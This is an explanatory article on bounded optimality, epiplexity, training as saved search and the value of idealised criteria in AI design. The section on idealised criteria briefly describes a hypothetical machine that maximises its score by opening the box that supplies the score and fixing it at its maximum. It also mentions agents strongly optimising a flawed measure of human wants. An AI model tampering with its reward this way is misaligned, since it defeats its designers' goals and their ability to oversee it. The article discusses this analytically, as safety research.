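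The designer may have to learn the networks from examples. Suppose each learned network is within ε of the best one with the same running time, and each estimate of accuracy is within ε′ of the truth. Russell and Subramanian prove that the resulting program scores within ε + 2ε′ of the optimum. The estimation error counts twice for the same reason as in Nakkiran's universal learner. With ε = 0.02 and ε′ = 0.01, the loss is at most 0.04. The guarantee holds with high probability and needs only a polynomial number of examples, as in PAC learning. But the learning happens before the sorter starts running, so its computing time does not affect the score.

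### Allowing a constant factor

Exact bounded optimality is sensitive to small details, since a slightly faster chip may have a different best program. Russell and Subramanian therefore define asymptotic bounded optimality, which ignores constant factors in the same way as the usual theory of algorithms. A program l has this property if there are numbers k and n₀ such that, for every rival l′ and every n above n₀,

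V*(l, kM, n, **E**) ≥ V*(l′, M, n, **E**).

Here kM is the machine M made k times faster, and V* is the program's lowest utility across environments of complexity n. The program matches any rival in sufficiently complex environments if its own machine is k times faster. (Another version gives the machine k times more memory.) An ordinary algorithm whose worst-case running time grows as slowly as possible is a special case.

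The definition allows a faster machine rather than extra time because extra time would not always be fair. Many of these programs control how long they run, and a late answer may be worth less.

This relaxation brings back a weakness of guarantees in the limit, because the definition places no bound on k or n₀. Russell and Subramanian say they would be happy with such a program unless k were enormous, but a program can meet the definition even if k is as large as the constants in Levin's search. Proving that k is small is therefore much more useful than proving only that some k exists.

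### Runs of 1, 2, 4 and 8 seconds

For unknown deadlines, k can be as small as 4. Many methods are contract algorithms, which must be given their running time in advance and may return nothing useful if stopped early. *Composing Real-Time Systems* (Russell and Zilberstein, 1991) gave a way to use them when the deadline is unknown. The program runs the method for 1 second, restarts it with 2 seconds, then 4, then 8, and keeps the result of the longest finished run.

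Suppose an interruption comes at second 1,022. The runs of 1 to 256 seconds took 511 seconds in total, and the 512-second run would have finished at second 1,023. The program has to use the result of the 256-second run, which lasted about a quarter of the elapsed time. This is nearly the worst case. In general, a run of 2ʲ seconds finishes at second 2ʲ⁺¹ − 1, and the next one at second 2ʲ⁺² − 1. Until then, the elapsed time is less than four times the length of the longest finished run.

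A machine four times as fast does in 256 seconds what the original machine does in 1,024. So if longer runs never give worse results, the program on the faster machine always does at least as well as a single run on the original planned in advance to end at the deadline. *Contract Scheduling With Predictions* (2020) describes this factor as a trade-off between processor speed and resilience to interruptions.

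If each run is b times as long as the one before, the worst-case factor approaches b²/(b − 1). This is lowest when b is 2, where it equals 4, and it rises to 4.5 when b is 1.5 or 3. *Decision-Theoretic Approaches for Improved Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (2025) restates the known result that no schedule can guarantee a factor below 4. Zilberstein et al. show in *Real-Time Problem-Solving with Contract Algorithms* that a designer with some statistical information about the deadline can use it to choose a better schedule.

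Russell and Subramanian use the doubling construction to build what they call universal programs, which are asymptotically bounded optimal for a broad family of ways that utility can depend on time. For the two-network sorter, such a program runs the best choice for a deadline of 1 second, then for 2 seconds, then for 4, so it runs the fast network twice and then the slow one. On a machine four times as fast, it gives a first answer after 0.25 seconds and a 97% accurate one after 1.5 seconds. The optimal list on the original machine gives the same answers after 1 and 5 seconds, so the universal program on the faster machine is never behind, whatever the pattern of arrivals.

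In the earlier case, where the next letter arrives within 10 seconds, the universal program scores about 0.900 on the faster machine, and a list designed for that pattern would score about 0.909. Not knowing the pattern therefore lowers the score by only about 0.009. The factor of 4 is a worst case, and the usual loss can be much smaller.

The program also needs a rule for when to stop. The mail sorter stops when the next letter arrives. If an answer instead loses value with each second of delay, the right time to stop depends on how fast it loses value, so someone has to set a target quality at which the program stops. Herbert Simon had proposed a similar rule for people, called satisficing, in which a decision-maker searches until an option reaches an "aspiration level".

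### Is it worth thinking for another second?

The designer of the mail sorter can work out the whole list in advance. An agent that faces more varied decisions may have to judge during each one whether to keep thinking. The value of a computation is the expected improvement in the decision minus the loss caused by the delay.

Suppose a chess program estimates that move A wins 50% of the time and move B wins 45%. Another second of search will change the estimate for B to either 65% or 25%, with equal probability. The program will play B if the estimate rises and A if it falls, so its average chance of winning after the search is 57.5%. That is a gain of 7.5 percentage points, or 5.5 if using a second of clock time lowers the chance of winning by 2 points. But if the search could only change the estimate for B to 49% or 41%, the program would play A either way. Searching would then lower its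 chance of winning by 2 points, however much it improved the estimate.

A rule that looks only one step ahead can stop too soon. Suppose that if the estimate for B reaches 49%, one more second of search will change it to 69% or 29%. The first second has no value on its own. But a program that searches for a second, and continues only if the estimate rises, gains 19 points a quarter of the time, or 4.75 points on average, and loses an average of 3 points to the time spent searching. Das (2006), in *On Agent-Based Modeling of Complex Systems*, notes that nearly all the algorithms developed for this purpose are short-sighted or have proven bounds only in very particular cases.

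The agent also needs probabilities for the results of computations it has not finished. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) points out that nobody can expect such estimates to obey the laws of probability, so the values an agent assigns to its unfinished searches may be inconsistent.

Making these estimates also takes resources, which leads to a regress. Das describes it in the notation of the economist John Conlisk. Let P be a decision problem and F(P) the problem of solving P while accounting for the resources used in thinking. Solving F(P) also takes thought, so the agent should solve F(F(P)) instead, and so on without end. Most work in economics and AI stops at F(P) and assumes that this is good enough.

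Bounded optimality avoids the regress because a program's score already reflects all the time it uses, at every level of reasoning about its own reasoning. Suppose a chess program spends a tenth of its time deciding which moves to examine. This is worthwhile if the program wins more games than it would by spending all its time on an undirected search. The designer can compare the two versions by having them play, so neither has to reason about whether its own reasoning is worthwhile. The best program may use only a crude rule for when to stop searching.

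The same trade-off arises in deciding how long a language model should reason before it answers. *Do AI Agents Know When a Task Is Simple?* (2026) measures waste in AI agents by dividing the effort they spend on a task by the minimum the task requires.

### Resource-rational analysis

Cognitive scientists use similar ideas to explain human behaviour. An essay published by Edge gives the example of deciding to pull a pedestrian out of the path of a car, which is of little use if the decision takes more than a few seconds. Resource-rational analysis treats a person's way of thinking as a good use of limited mental resources. In *Humans*, the psychologist Tom Griffiths calls it closely related to Russell's bounded optimality. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) describes a version in which the agent's utility function includes a penalty for thinking.

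For example, suppose someone chooses between two options by imagining how things might turn out. Each imagined outcome points to the better option 70% of the time, and the person follows the majority. They choose correctly 70% of the time after imagining one outcome, 78% after three and 92% after eleven. If a right choice is worth 1 and the time to imagine each outcome is worth 0.05, the person should stop after one, for a net value of 0.65. If that time is worth 0.01, they should continue to eleven. Someone who decides after imagining a single outcome may therefore be making the best use of their time, even if they look careless.

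This kind of explanation depends heavily on the assumed costs. *On the Complexity of Bayesian Signal Processing* (2026) notes that different ways of representing cognitive cost predict different behaviour, such as a simple heuristic or a muted response to new evidence. Unless researchers measure the costs separately, they can make many mistakes look optimal by picking a suitable cost. *Pushing the Bounds of Bounded Optimality and Rationality* (2023) proposes that thinking can change some of a person's limits, which would make those limits part of what the person optimises, whereas bounded optimality takes the machine as given.

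The approach also matters for AI systems that have to work out what people want. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* mentions proposals to use it this way, since people have limited cognitive abilities and perhaps not even consistent preferences. For example, if a chess player overlooks a winning move, a system that ignores the player's limits might wrongly conclude that the player doesn't want to win.

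### Who finds the best program?

Bounded optimality moves the hard part of the problem from the agent to its designer. Das accepts that designing an optimal program for any reasonably complex task will be extremely hard, and that proving a program optimal may be hard too. Even the mail sorter can become difficult to design. The table of lists has a column for every possible time, so measuring time in microseconds instead of seconds makes the table a million times larger. Russell and Subramanian report a proof by John Binder that if the designer can learn the deadline's probabilities only by looking them up one at a time, any exact method needs exponentially many look-ups in the worst case. Rounding the figures gives a good approximation in polynomial time.

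One reply is that the designer does this computation only once, while an agent that reasons about its own reasoning has to do extra computation for every decision. If a week of computing produces a better program for a machine that sorts six letters a minute for ten years, the design work averages about 0.02 seconds per letter. This approach works when the possible programs have a simple structure, as lists of networks do, but it doesn't help with an unstructured search through 2^(2²⁶) programs.

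For harder tasks, Das recommends using the best program found so far and relying on good engineering instead of proof. The program is then not guaranteed to be optimal, but programs for the same machine and tasks can still be usefully ranked by their expected utility. By contrast, a general method can construct the BRIAs of Oesterheld and colleagues, but these agents need only behave well in the limit.

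The ranking also depends on which tasks the designer expects. If letters arrive exactly 4 seconds apart, the slow network alone is optimal and scores 0.97. If they arrive 3.9 seconds apart, it scores 0, while the fast network still scores 0.60. Universal programs make the ranking less dependent on timing, but it still depends on what the tasks are. Das describes an agent that has to make 100 yes-or-no predictions, learning the right answer after each one. Full Bayesian updating would take too much computation, and none of the standard learning algorithms is clearly best across all domains. Even specifying an exact limit on computing time would not determine which algorithm to use.

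Das replies that designers should test agents on the problems they would meet if deployed, as realistically as possible. Designers can do this only if they know where the agent will be used. A general agent also has to divide its machine's resources among many tasks, so the best program overall may be worse at each task than a specialised program. Das suggests that some human heuristics that look irrational in isolation may be optimal across all the tasks a person faces. If the tasks include a trap like the risky button, the optimal program depends on the designer's prior probabilities.

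Learning adds a further complication, which Russell and Subramanian leave unresolved. If an agent's program is too small to hold everything it could usefully learn, the agent may have no stable best configuration and may have to keep rewriting itself. What it learns can also change the tasks it meets later.

Oesterheld and colleagues object that the designer may face the same paradoxes as the agent. In their Simplified Adversarial Offer, an agent that knows the value of both options cannot consistently take the better one. The designer faces no such contradiction at first. A deterministic program earns 1/2 if it takes the sure payment and 0 if it takes the other option, so the program that takes the sure payment is better.

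The contradiction returns if something in the environment can predict the designer. Suppose a designer must install one of two programs. The first always earns 1/2. The second earns 1 if a simulation of the designer's procedure would install the first, and 0 otherwise. The designer cannot reliably install the better program, for the same reason the agent could not reliably choose the better action: if the simulation is accurate, whichever program the designer installs, the other would have earned more. If someone else chooses the design procedure, the same problem arises when the environment can predict that person.

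The same difficulty also arises in a less exotic form. Once the machine, the environments and their probabilities are fully specified, which program is best is a logical fact, like the 10¹⁰⁰-th digit of π. The definition of bounded optimality does not assume that the agent is logically omniscient, but a designer who had to apply it exactly might need to be.

How much these objections matter depends on the application. Engineers choosing a network for a mail sorting office can compare programs without any paradox, because the mail doesn't depend on which network they are likely to install. The objections do apply to two firms that design trading programs to exploit each other, because the best design for each firm depends on what the other expects it to build.

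## What can a learner with limited computation extract from data, and what does training buy it?

Designers now usually train a machine instead of writing its whole program by hand, so the resulting program depends on what a learner with a given computing budget can find in the data. Classical measures of information are a poor guide to this because they are defined for an observer with unlimited computation.

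### Why classical measures misjudge a bounded learner

Shannon entropy is the smallest average number of bits that a code needs to record an outcome. If a pseudorandom generator stretches a random 256-bit seed into a million bits, the output has only 256 bits of entropy, because the seed determines all of it. The output's time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity is also low, but a fast learner without the seed cannot tell the output from coin flips.

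Classical measures can also miss useful structure. AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength at chess by playing against itself, started with only the rules and a training algorithm, both of which have short descriptions. By the classical measures, running a fixed program adds almost no information, so the megabytes of chess knowledge in the trained network count as almost no new information.

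Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, propose two measures that depend on the observer's computing time. They consider every program that can, within T steps, both generate sample data and calculate the probability it gives to any particular data. For random data X, they choose the program P that minimises

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)].

Here |P| is the program's length in bits, and the second term is the average number of bits needed to record the data using the program's probabilities. For the best program, |P| is the data's **epiplexity**, which measures the structure that an observer with this budget can extract. The second term is then the data's **time-bounded entropy**, which measures what still looks random to that observer.

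Suppose the data are a million battery test results, and only four programs are available.

| Program | Speed | Length in bits | Bits to record the results | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treats each result as a coin flip | Fast | 100 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,100 |
| Predicts each result with 90% accuracy | Fast | 5,000 | 469,000 | 474,000 |
| Adds thousands of special cases | Fast | 200,000 | 300,000 | 500,000 |
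| Simulates each battery exactly | Slow | 2,000 | 0 | 2,000 |

Under a short time limit, the 90% program gives the lowest total, so the epiplexity is 5,000 bits and the time-bounded entropy is 469,000 bits. If the limit is long enough to run the simulation, these fall to 2,000 and 0 bits. More computing time can therefore reduce both the structure an observer needs and the apparent randomness.

For a secure generator with n output bits, Finzi and colleagues prove that the time-bounded entropy for polynomial-time observers is almost n, while the epiplexity is almost constant. The seed must be random, because the best program could contain a fixed seed and predict every bit. The formal definition limits the chosen program's running time but not the time needed to find that program.

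Theory has not yet shown that data can have much epiplexity. Assuming that one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert), Finzi and colleagues prove that some n-bit data have epiplexity of at least order log n. For a trillion bits, this bound is about 40 bits, ignoring constants. They acknowledge that logarithmic growth is far slower than the growth they see in natural data.

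### Estimating epiplexity from a training run

Nobody can search all programs, so Finzi and colleagues train neural networks and use the training run as a compressed description of the trained network. Writing out every weight instead would greatly overstate how much a large network had learned from a small dataset.

Their simpler method, prequential coding, estimates this from the loss curve. Before the network trains on each new token (a small unit of data, such as a piece of a word), they record its loss, which is the number of bits needed to encode that token using the network's predictions. The estimate is the area between the curve of these losses and the final loss. If the loss falls in a straight line from 8 bits per token to 3 over a million tokens and then stays there, the area is 2.5 million bits. If it falls from 8 to 1 over 1,000 tokens, also in a straight line, and then stays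 there, the area is only 3,500 bits, because the pattern was easy to learn. On random data the loss never falls, so the estimate is zero.

This method is a heuristic because it subtracts one upper bound from another, which does not give an upper bound on the difference, and because it does not guarantee that a description of the estimated length can run within the time limit. A stricter method, requential coding, trains a student network on samples from a teacher network. At each step it counts the bits needed to specify which sample to use, given the student's current predictions. Together, these bits describe the student exactly, and replaying the training takes a known time. Requential coding is typically 2 to 10 times slower, and the prequential estimates are usually several times larger, but the two methods rank similar datasets in much the same way.

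Both methods include training time in the budget, but they can detect only structure that the network learns. Suppose a fixed parity function labels random 100-bit codes without errors. A program of about 100 bits plus a constant can predict every label from the codes. Gradient descent generally fails to find this program, so both methods would probably classify the labels as random. A high estimate of time-bounded entropy can therefore reflect a weakness of the training method.

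### What networks extracted in experiments

Finzi and colleagues first used cellular automata, which are rows of cells that hold 0 or 1. At each step, a fixed rule sets every cell from its own value and those of its two neighbours. They trained a network to take a random row of 64 cells and predict the row 48 steps later. Each dataset had 100 million tokens.

| Rule | What happened in training | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
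|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | The network quickly learned a periodic pattern | Low | Low |
| 30 | The network made no progress | High | Low |
| 54 | The loss kept falling slowly | Medium | High |

The programs for the three rules are almost equally short, so a program's length does not show how much a network can learn from the program's output.

The order of the data also matters, although classical measures ignore it. The researchers trained networks on records of online chess games. One version listed the moves and then the final board, which is easy to compute from the moves. The other gave the board first, so the network had to work out how the game might have reached it. With enough computation, the board-first data had both higher time-bounded entropy and higher epiplexity. The network trained on this harder-to-predict version also learned more that it could reuse. After further training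 on new tasks, it solved chess puzzles about as well as the other network and was clearly more accurate at judging which side was ahead.

A good predictor may need capabilities that the program generating the data lacks. In one experiment, researchers ran the cellular automaton rule 30 for four steps on 32 random cells and hid h of the starting cells from the network. The network eventually reached the best possible loss, but the computation required grew exponentially with h, which is consistent with testing all 2^h possible starting rows.

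In an easier version, a table gave the probability of each of eight symbols following another, and the network received only part of the table. It learned to use that part and to infer the rest from a 512-symbol sequence. The program that generated the sequence had the whole table, so it didn't need to infer anything. Epiplexity was highest when the network received some but not all of the table, because it then needed both skills.

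More computation can also make a simpler solution, like the slow battery simulation, practical. For rule 54, the researchers compared a network that predicted the final row directly with one that also worked through the intermediate rows. At small budgets, the direct network did better, and its epiplexity rose as it learned more about the patterns that emerge. Beyond a certain budget, the step-by-step network suddenly gave a much shorter total description and a lower epiplexity. It had probably learned the simple rule and now had enough computation to apply it repeatedly.

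In tests on natural data with a budget of 6 × 10¹⁸ operations and networks of up to 160 million parameters, web text had the highest epiplexity, followed by chess games and then small images. More than 99% of the information in the images was random to the network, mostly the exact values of pixels. Language also ranked first in estimates from published scaling laws for a trillion tokens and 10²⁵ operations. This fits the observation that training on text transfers to more kinds of tasks than training on images, but comparing a few data types cannot show that epiplexity is the reason.

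Finzi and colleagues stress that epiplexity does not measure whether the structure is useful for a particular task. They also examined an existing method for selecting training data, which had improved a 1.3-billion-parameter model's results on other tasks. The selected data had higher estimated epiplexity. But some of this agreement follows from how the two are calculated, because the method favours data on which the loss is falling fastest and the estimate measures the area under a falling loss curve.

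### Training as saved search time

Some tasks, such as writing code that must pass a set of tests, come with a reliable way to check answers. Levin's universal search would eventually solve any such task that has a solution. In *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, Achille and Soatto (2025) argue that training mainly saves search time on these tasks.

They study language models that write a chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning that leads to an answer. They define the "proper time" of a successful chain h as T(h)/ν(h), where T(h) is its length and ν(h) is the probability that the model writes it. A chain of 1,000 tokens with probability 2⁻²⁰ has a proper time of about a billion. They show that a search can find the chain in at most about twice that many steps if it always extends the partial chain with the lowest ratio of length to probability.

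If training on data D raises the probability of the same chain to ν(h|D), its length cancels out:

log₂(speed-up) = log₂ ν(h|D) − log₂ ν(h).

Raising the probability from 2⁻⁶⁰ to 2⁻²⁰ makes the search 2⁴⁰ (about a trillion) times faster. Achille and Soatto call the right-hand side the information that the data share with the solution. The equation is a theorem, but it follows directly from the definition of proper time. It does not predict how much any particular dataset will help.

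Their next result bounds the speed-up. Suppose a process q generates the training examples and the new task independently. The examples can then help only by revealing something about q. For an ideal solver, the logarithm of the speed-up is therefore at most K(q), the Kolmogorov complexity of the process. If the process is Solomonoff's universal prior, which has a very short description, there is almost nothing to learn. Achille and Soatto conclude that learning helps most when the source of the data is complex.

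That conclusion is hard to apply to actual networks. Even for an ideal solver, a process with a 100-bit description allows a speed-up of up to 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, a constant but enormous factor. The bound also assumes that the solver compresses data as well as possible before training. Suppose every correct chain is a string of 1,000 zeros. An untrained network that gives each bit a 50% chance of being zero assigns this chain a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, and training can raise it almost to 1. The logarithm of the speed-up is nearly 1,000 bits, although a much shorter program describes the process.

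Chess also has simple rules, yet training greatly reduces the search needed. This fits a conjecture by Finzi and colleagues that there is no fixed limit on how far the epiplexity of data can exceed the length of the program that generates them.

### How much training replaces how much thinking?

To predict the benefit of more training data, Achille and Soatto assume a version of Hilberg's law. It says that the information shared by two successive stretches of text grows as a power of their length. If training uses n tokens, the solution has T tokens and n is much larger than T, their formula becomes

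log₂(speed-up) ≈ T^β − βT/n^(1−β).

The first term is the most that training can save, and the second is the part of that saving not yet achieved after n tokens. Achille and Soatto use β ≈ 0.8 for natural language. For a chain of 10,000 tokens, the maximum saving is about 1,585 bits if the unspecified constant is set to 1.

| Training tokens | Bits of speed-up still missing | Search time compared with unlimited training data |
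|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁰ | 80 | 10²⁴ times as long |
| 10¹² | 32 | 4 billion times as long |
| 10¹⁵ | 8 | 260 times as long |
| 10²⁰ | 0.8 | 1.7 times as long |

On these figures, doubling the training data would halve the search time at 10¹⁵ tokens but cut it by only 7% at 10²⁰. A designer could use such a calculation to decide whether to train the model more or run it longer on each task.

These estimates are very sensitive to β. Achille and Soatto say the required training data should grow as T^(1/(1−β)), which is T⁵ when β is 0.8 and gives 10²⁰ tokens for this chain. Their example instead uses an exponent of 1.25 and arrives at about 100,000 tokens. By their formula, about half of the 1,585 bits would still be missing after that many tokens, though they call their figure a clear underestimate for a model trained from scratch.

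The formula is a theorem only if the assumed law holds. Achille and Soatto prove that the law holds for an artificial source that keeps restating facts from an unlimited supply, where some facts are common and most are very rare. They also assume that the learner remembers every useful fact the first time it appears. Whether chains of thought follow the same law as ordinary text is an empirical question.

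They also warn that a larger thinking budget can reduce the need to learn. If a problem takes 2⁶⁰ steps without training, a model with a budget of 2⁴⁰ steps must gain at least 20 bits from its data, while one with 2⁶⁰ steps needs none. They call a model that relies on brute force a "savant", and recommend penalising search time during training. The argument gives only the minimum such a model must learn, and it may learn more.

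### Deciding when to stop thinking

A model also has to divide its computing time among attempts. Letting every attempt run to the end can waste a lot of that time, because a few may be extremely long. Suppose a model solves a problem within 1,000 tokens in 50% of attempts, and within 10,000 tokens in 60%. If it restarts after every 1,000 tokens, it needs at most 2,000 tokens on average to solve the problem. If it restarts after every 10,000, the same calculation gives an upper limit of about 16,700. Achille and Soatto note that a known schedule of short and long attempts comes within a logarithmic factor of the best fixed cutoff, without needing to know that cutoff in advance.

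If answers vary in quality, the model must also decide whether its current answer is good enough. Achille and Soatto adapt the economist Martin Weitzman's rule for searching closed boxes with unknown prizes. For each attempt, the model calculates the value z at which the expected improvement over z equals the cost of trying. It makes attempts in descending order of z and stops when its best answer is worth at least the highest remaining z.

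Suppose an attempt uses computation valued at 0.06 and has a 30% chance of producing a perfect answer, worth 1, and otherwise produces nothing. The break-even answer value z satisfies 0.3 × (1 − z) = 0.06, so z is 0.8. A model should try again if its best answer so far is worth 0.7 and stop if it is worth 0.85. If the computation is valued at 0.15 instead, z falls to 0.5 and the model should stop in both cases.

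Unlike the one-step estimates of the value of computation described earlier, this rule is optimal for the whole search, but only if the model knows the distribution of possible results and the attempts are independent. A model's attempts at the same problem usually aren't independent, since a failure suggests that the problem is hard. Achille and Soatto acknowledge that the rule may not be optimal in such cases. They add that a practical model would have to learn to forecast how much computation an attempt will take and how likely it is to improve the answer.

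### Learning from worked solutions

Training on worked solutions can also reduce the number of examples a learner needs. In *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning*, Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran (2026) study an unknown rule that adds one token at a time, where the T-th added token is the answer. The learner trains on questions paired either with only the final answer or with the whole chain of added tokens. Either way, it is tested only on the final answer.

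If the rule comes from a class of VC dimension d, earlier work by Joshi and colleagues (2025) showed that learning from answers alone needs a number of examples that grows at most in proportion to T. Hanneke and colleagues prove that almost any growth rate between constant and proportional occurs for some class. With whole chains, the number does not depend on T at all. It is at most

(c/ε)(log(1/ε) + log(1/δ)),

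where c depends only on the class. In the worst case for learning from answers, going from 10 steps to 1,000 can require about 100 times as many examples, whereas the bound for whole chains stays the same. For classes in the constant case, longer solutions do not require more examples even without the chains.

A simple count shows why chains help so much. A set of m chains contains mT steps, each a labelled example of the rule. By the Sauer–Shelah lemma, the class can produce at most about (mT)^d label patterns on these steps, and the logarithm of that number grows only like d log(mT). With 1,000 chains, going from 10 steps to 10,000 raises the logarithm by only 75%. Joshi and colleagues had already proved a bound that grows with the logarithm of T, so removing the remaining dependence on T matters more for theory than for practice. The constant c can also be large, because the proof allows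 it to grow exponentially with d, although it is much smaller for many natural classes.

This result concerns only how much data a learner needs. If the rule for the next token is pseudorandom, a learner with enough chains may still have no fast way to learn it. For parity functions, however, intermediate results can also remove the computational obstacle, as with the one-layer transformer described earlier.

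The theorem assumes that every chain follows the true rule exactly and that each question has one right answer. Real worked solutions contain errors, and many problems have several good answers. *CoT Information* (2025) defines an agnostic version of the task, in which there may be no rule in the class that fits every chain and answer. The learner only has to predict answers nearly as well as the best rule in the class.

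### Do trained networks approximate universal learners?

*Recurrent Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Succinct Learning Algorithms* (Goel, Kakade and colleagues, 2022) proves that a simple neural architecture can match any learning algorithm that has a short program and runs in polynomial time. For example, the architecture can learn parity functions as well as Gaussian elimination does.

The network applies one small set of weights to every 3 × 3 patch of a grid and repeats this over many layers. With suitable weights, the grid acts as the memory of a Turing machine, and each layer carries out one step of the machine. Gradient descent stores the training examples in the network's first layer but never changes the shared weights that determine the algorithm. The method draws those weights at random, restarts many times and keeps the network that does best on held-out data.

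This is essentially Nakkiran's universal learner in the form of a neural network, and it has the same practical problem. For a Turing machine with s states, the proof guarantees a success probability of at least s^(−cs²) per attempt, for some constant c. With ten states and c = 1, that is 10⁻¹⁰⁰. Goel and colleagues say their constants are far too large to be practical. Their proof shows that a network can run any short learning algorithm, but not that gradient descent can discover one.

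*Learning Universal Predictors* (2024) trains networks on data from a universal Turing machine so that they approximate Solomonoff induction, and reports that such data can help them learn general prediction strategies. The approach makes sense because, if programs generate the training sequences and shorter programs are more likely, the predictor with the lowest average loss is Solomonoff's mixture of programs. In practice, the programs must be short and fast, so a network can at best approximate a limited version of this mixture.

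These results are compatible with Achille and Soatto's claim that data from the universal prior leave almost nothing to learn, because the claim concerns an ideal solver that already has that prior, unlike an untrained network. The prior takes few bits to describe but an enormous amount of computation to apply, so training can still give a network a fast approximation.

Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, analyze how much error such an approximation can add. Suppose a predictor's expected loss, summed over a whole sequence, is at most η bits above the best possible. Its extra squared error is then at most of order η when averaged over environments in the same proportions as in training, but it can be of order η/w in a single environment with prior weight w.

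To see why, suppose a certain opening appears in only one of 2³⁰ sequences, and the predictor assigns probability 1/2 to each value of the next 10 million bits after it. This raises its average loss by at most 0.01 bits because the opening is so rare. But in an environment that always starts with that opening, the squared error over those predictions is about 5 million, summed over both possible values of each bit. If that environment has a prior weight of 2⁻³⁰, the exact mixture's total error is at most about 21. Li and Teng prove that errors of this kind are possible in infinitely many computable environments, however small η is.

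Li and Teng also bound the average error when the learner is used on a different mix of tasks from the one it was trained on. If no environment is more than C times as common in use as in training, the average error is at most of order log C + Cη. With η = 0.01, and ignoring constant factors, this is about 8 when C is 100 but about 10,000 when C is a million. They therefore see a case for adding targeted or synthetic training data for important tasks that are rare in the original data, since this lowers C for those tasks.

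## Do idealised criteria help in building learning agents?

Solomonoff induction is an ideal that nobody can run, but some researchers train networks to imitate it. Researchers disagree about whether ideals help designers more generally. Some think that nobody understands a problem until they can say how to solve it with unlimited computation. Others think that such solutions point designers in the wrong direction.

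### Chess before and after Shannon

In an 1836 essay, Edgar Allan Poe correctly concluded that the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing machine, had a person inside. He also argued that no machine could play chess, because a chess position does not determine the next move, whereas each step in a calculation follows necessarily from the one before. In 1950, the mathematician Claude Shannon described a program that would play perfectly by searching every line of play. The search is finite because a game ends in a draw after 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move. No computer could complete it, and Deep Blue did not beat the world champion until 1997, but Shannon, unlike Poe, knew what work a chess program had to do.

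Nate Soares uses this history in *MIRI's Approach* (2015) to explain the strategy of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He argues that someone who cannot say how to solve a problem even with a computer the size of Jupiter is probably not ready to design a practical approximation. MIRI therefore looked for problems that would stay unsolved even with unlimited computing power and a very simple goal.

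Soares's example is a machine that should make as much diamond as possible. A program like AIXI could maximise a score it received from outside without ever looking inside its models of the world, but nothing outside the machine supplies a count of diamonds. The machine would have to find the carbon atoms in its own model, and keep finding them after it discovered that atoms consist of smaller particles. Soares wrote that nobody knew how to program this for any computer.

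Assuming unlimited computation can also expose a flaw in a goal. If the score comes from a box the machine can open, the plan with the highest score is probably to open the box and fix the score at its maximum. *Unbounded analysis*, an article on this method, says AIXI first let researchers describe with complete precision a mismatch between a machine's goals and its designers' values. The flaw does not come from a shortage of computation, so a closer approximation to AIXI would be more likely to show it.

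Garrabrant and colleagues make a related case for logical induction. Practical systems that reason about programs, or about their own beliefs, will have to use heuristics. Garrabrant and colleagues expect such systems to be more reliable if designers can relate the heuristics to an algorithm with proven good behaviour. Ordinary probability theory cannot fill this role because it assumes logical omniscience.

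Designers could rely on testing instead, but tests cover only what the designers think to include. Soares describes a 2002 experiment in which Bird and Layzell used an evolutionary search to design an oscillating circuit. One of the resulting circuits used the tracks on its board as a radio receiver and amplified a signal from a nearby computer. Tests on a simulated board without radio waves would have missed this, though a theory of ideal search would not have predicted it either.

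### Where unlimited computation misleads

Russell and Subramanian doubt that calculatively rational programs, which would give the right answer if they had enough time, are good starting points for practical ones. Shannon's exhaustive search illustrates the difficulty. If the program examines one line of play after another and a clock stops it after three minutes, it will have covered only games that begin with the same few moves and will not have examined any alternatives. A usable program also needs a way to evaluate unfinished games, such as counting the pieces on each side, which Shannon considered but perfect play does not require.

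Defenders of the ideal can reply that later improvements still depended on Shannon's idea. Alpha-beta pruning, for example, skips branches of the search that cannot affect the choice of move, which makes sense only if one already thinks of chess as a search through a tree.

The mail sorter is a harder case for idealised criteria. When the deadline is unknown, its best program runs the fast network first, and studying a sorter with unlimited time would not reveal the value of that step.

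*Unbounded analysis* supports the method but warns of several mistakes. Nobody can run the programs, so errors are harder to catch. A researcher might write that a chess program should choose the move with the most "goodness", and represent it with a Greek letter, without saying how to calculate it. To avoid this, the article recommends trying to write pseudocode that would work on an unlimited computer.

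Researchers can also simplify away the difficulty they wanted to study. Suppose they want to know how an agent can trust a successor it plans to build. An agent with unlimited computation could simulate the successor exactly, but it would have to be larger than the successor, which rules out building a more capable one. According to the article, one warning sign is that the paper was very easy to write. The risk is especially serious for research on bounded agents, because assuming unlimited computation removes the question of what to compute.

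### Is there a simple theory to find?

In 2018, the AI researcher Richard Ngo questioned an assumption behind much of this research, which he called "realism about rationality". *Something like realism about rationality*, a wiki article about the debate, quotes his description of a mindset in which intelligence is "more like momentum than like fitness". Physicists can define momentum with a short equation, but biologists can't do the same for an animal's fitness, because it depends on the animal's whole body and environment. Ngo suspected that intelligence is messy in the way fitness is, and doubted that there is one correct degree of belief for a reasoner with limited computation. He did not count AIXI as a simple theory of intelligence, just as he would not count physics as a simple theory of biology.

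Matrix multiplication gives his suspicion some support. The schoolbook method for multiplying two n × n tables of numbers takes about n³ steps and fits in a few lines of code. Methods that take about n^2.8 steps are more complicated, and those that take about n^2.4 steps are much more complicated than that. If faster methods for such a simple task are this complicated, the best program for a particular machine may have no simple description.

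Vanessa Kosoy, whose work on delegation and robust bandits came up earlier, replies that a theory becomes messier as it covers more detail. A theory that requires only polynomial time can be simple because it does not depend on a particular machine, whereas a theory of the best program for one chip has to describe the chip. She compares the study of intelligence to a tower in which each higher floor adds details about the hardware, the goal or the environment. Designers need the upper floors too, but she thinks the main danger from AI comes from the bottom one, because an agent that strongly optimises a flawed measure of what people want may produce something they do not want, whatever hardware it uses.

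Abram Demski, a co-author of the BRIA paper, denies that the research depends on intelligence having a theory as precise as that of momentum. Evolutionary theory explains much about animals even though nobody can specify an exact fitness function. Critics answer that engineers can build complex systems only on theories that make precise predictions, because errors accumulate when one part of a design depends on another. On their view, a theory as imprecise as that of fitness might explain an agent's behaviour without helping anyone build a safer agent.

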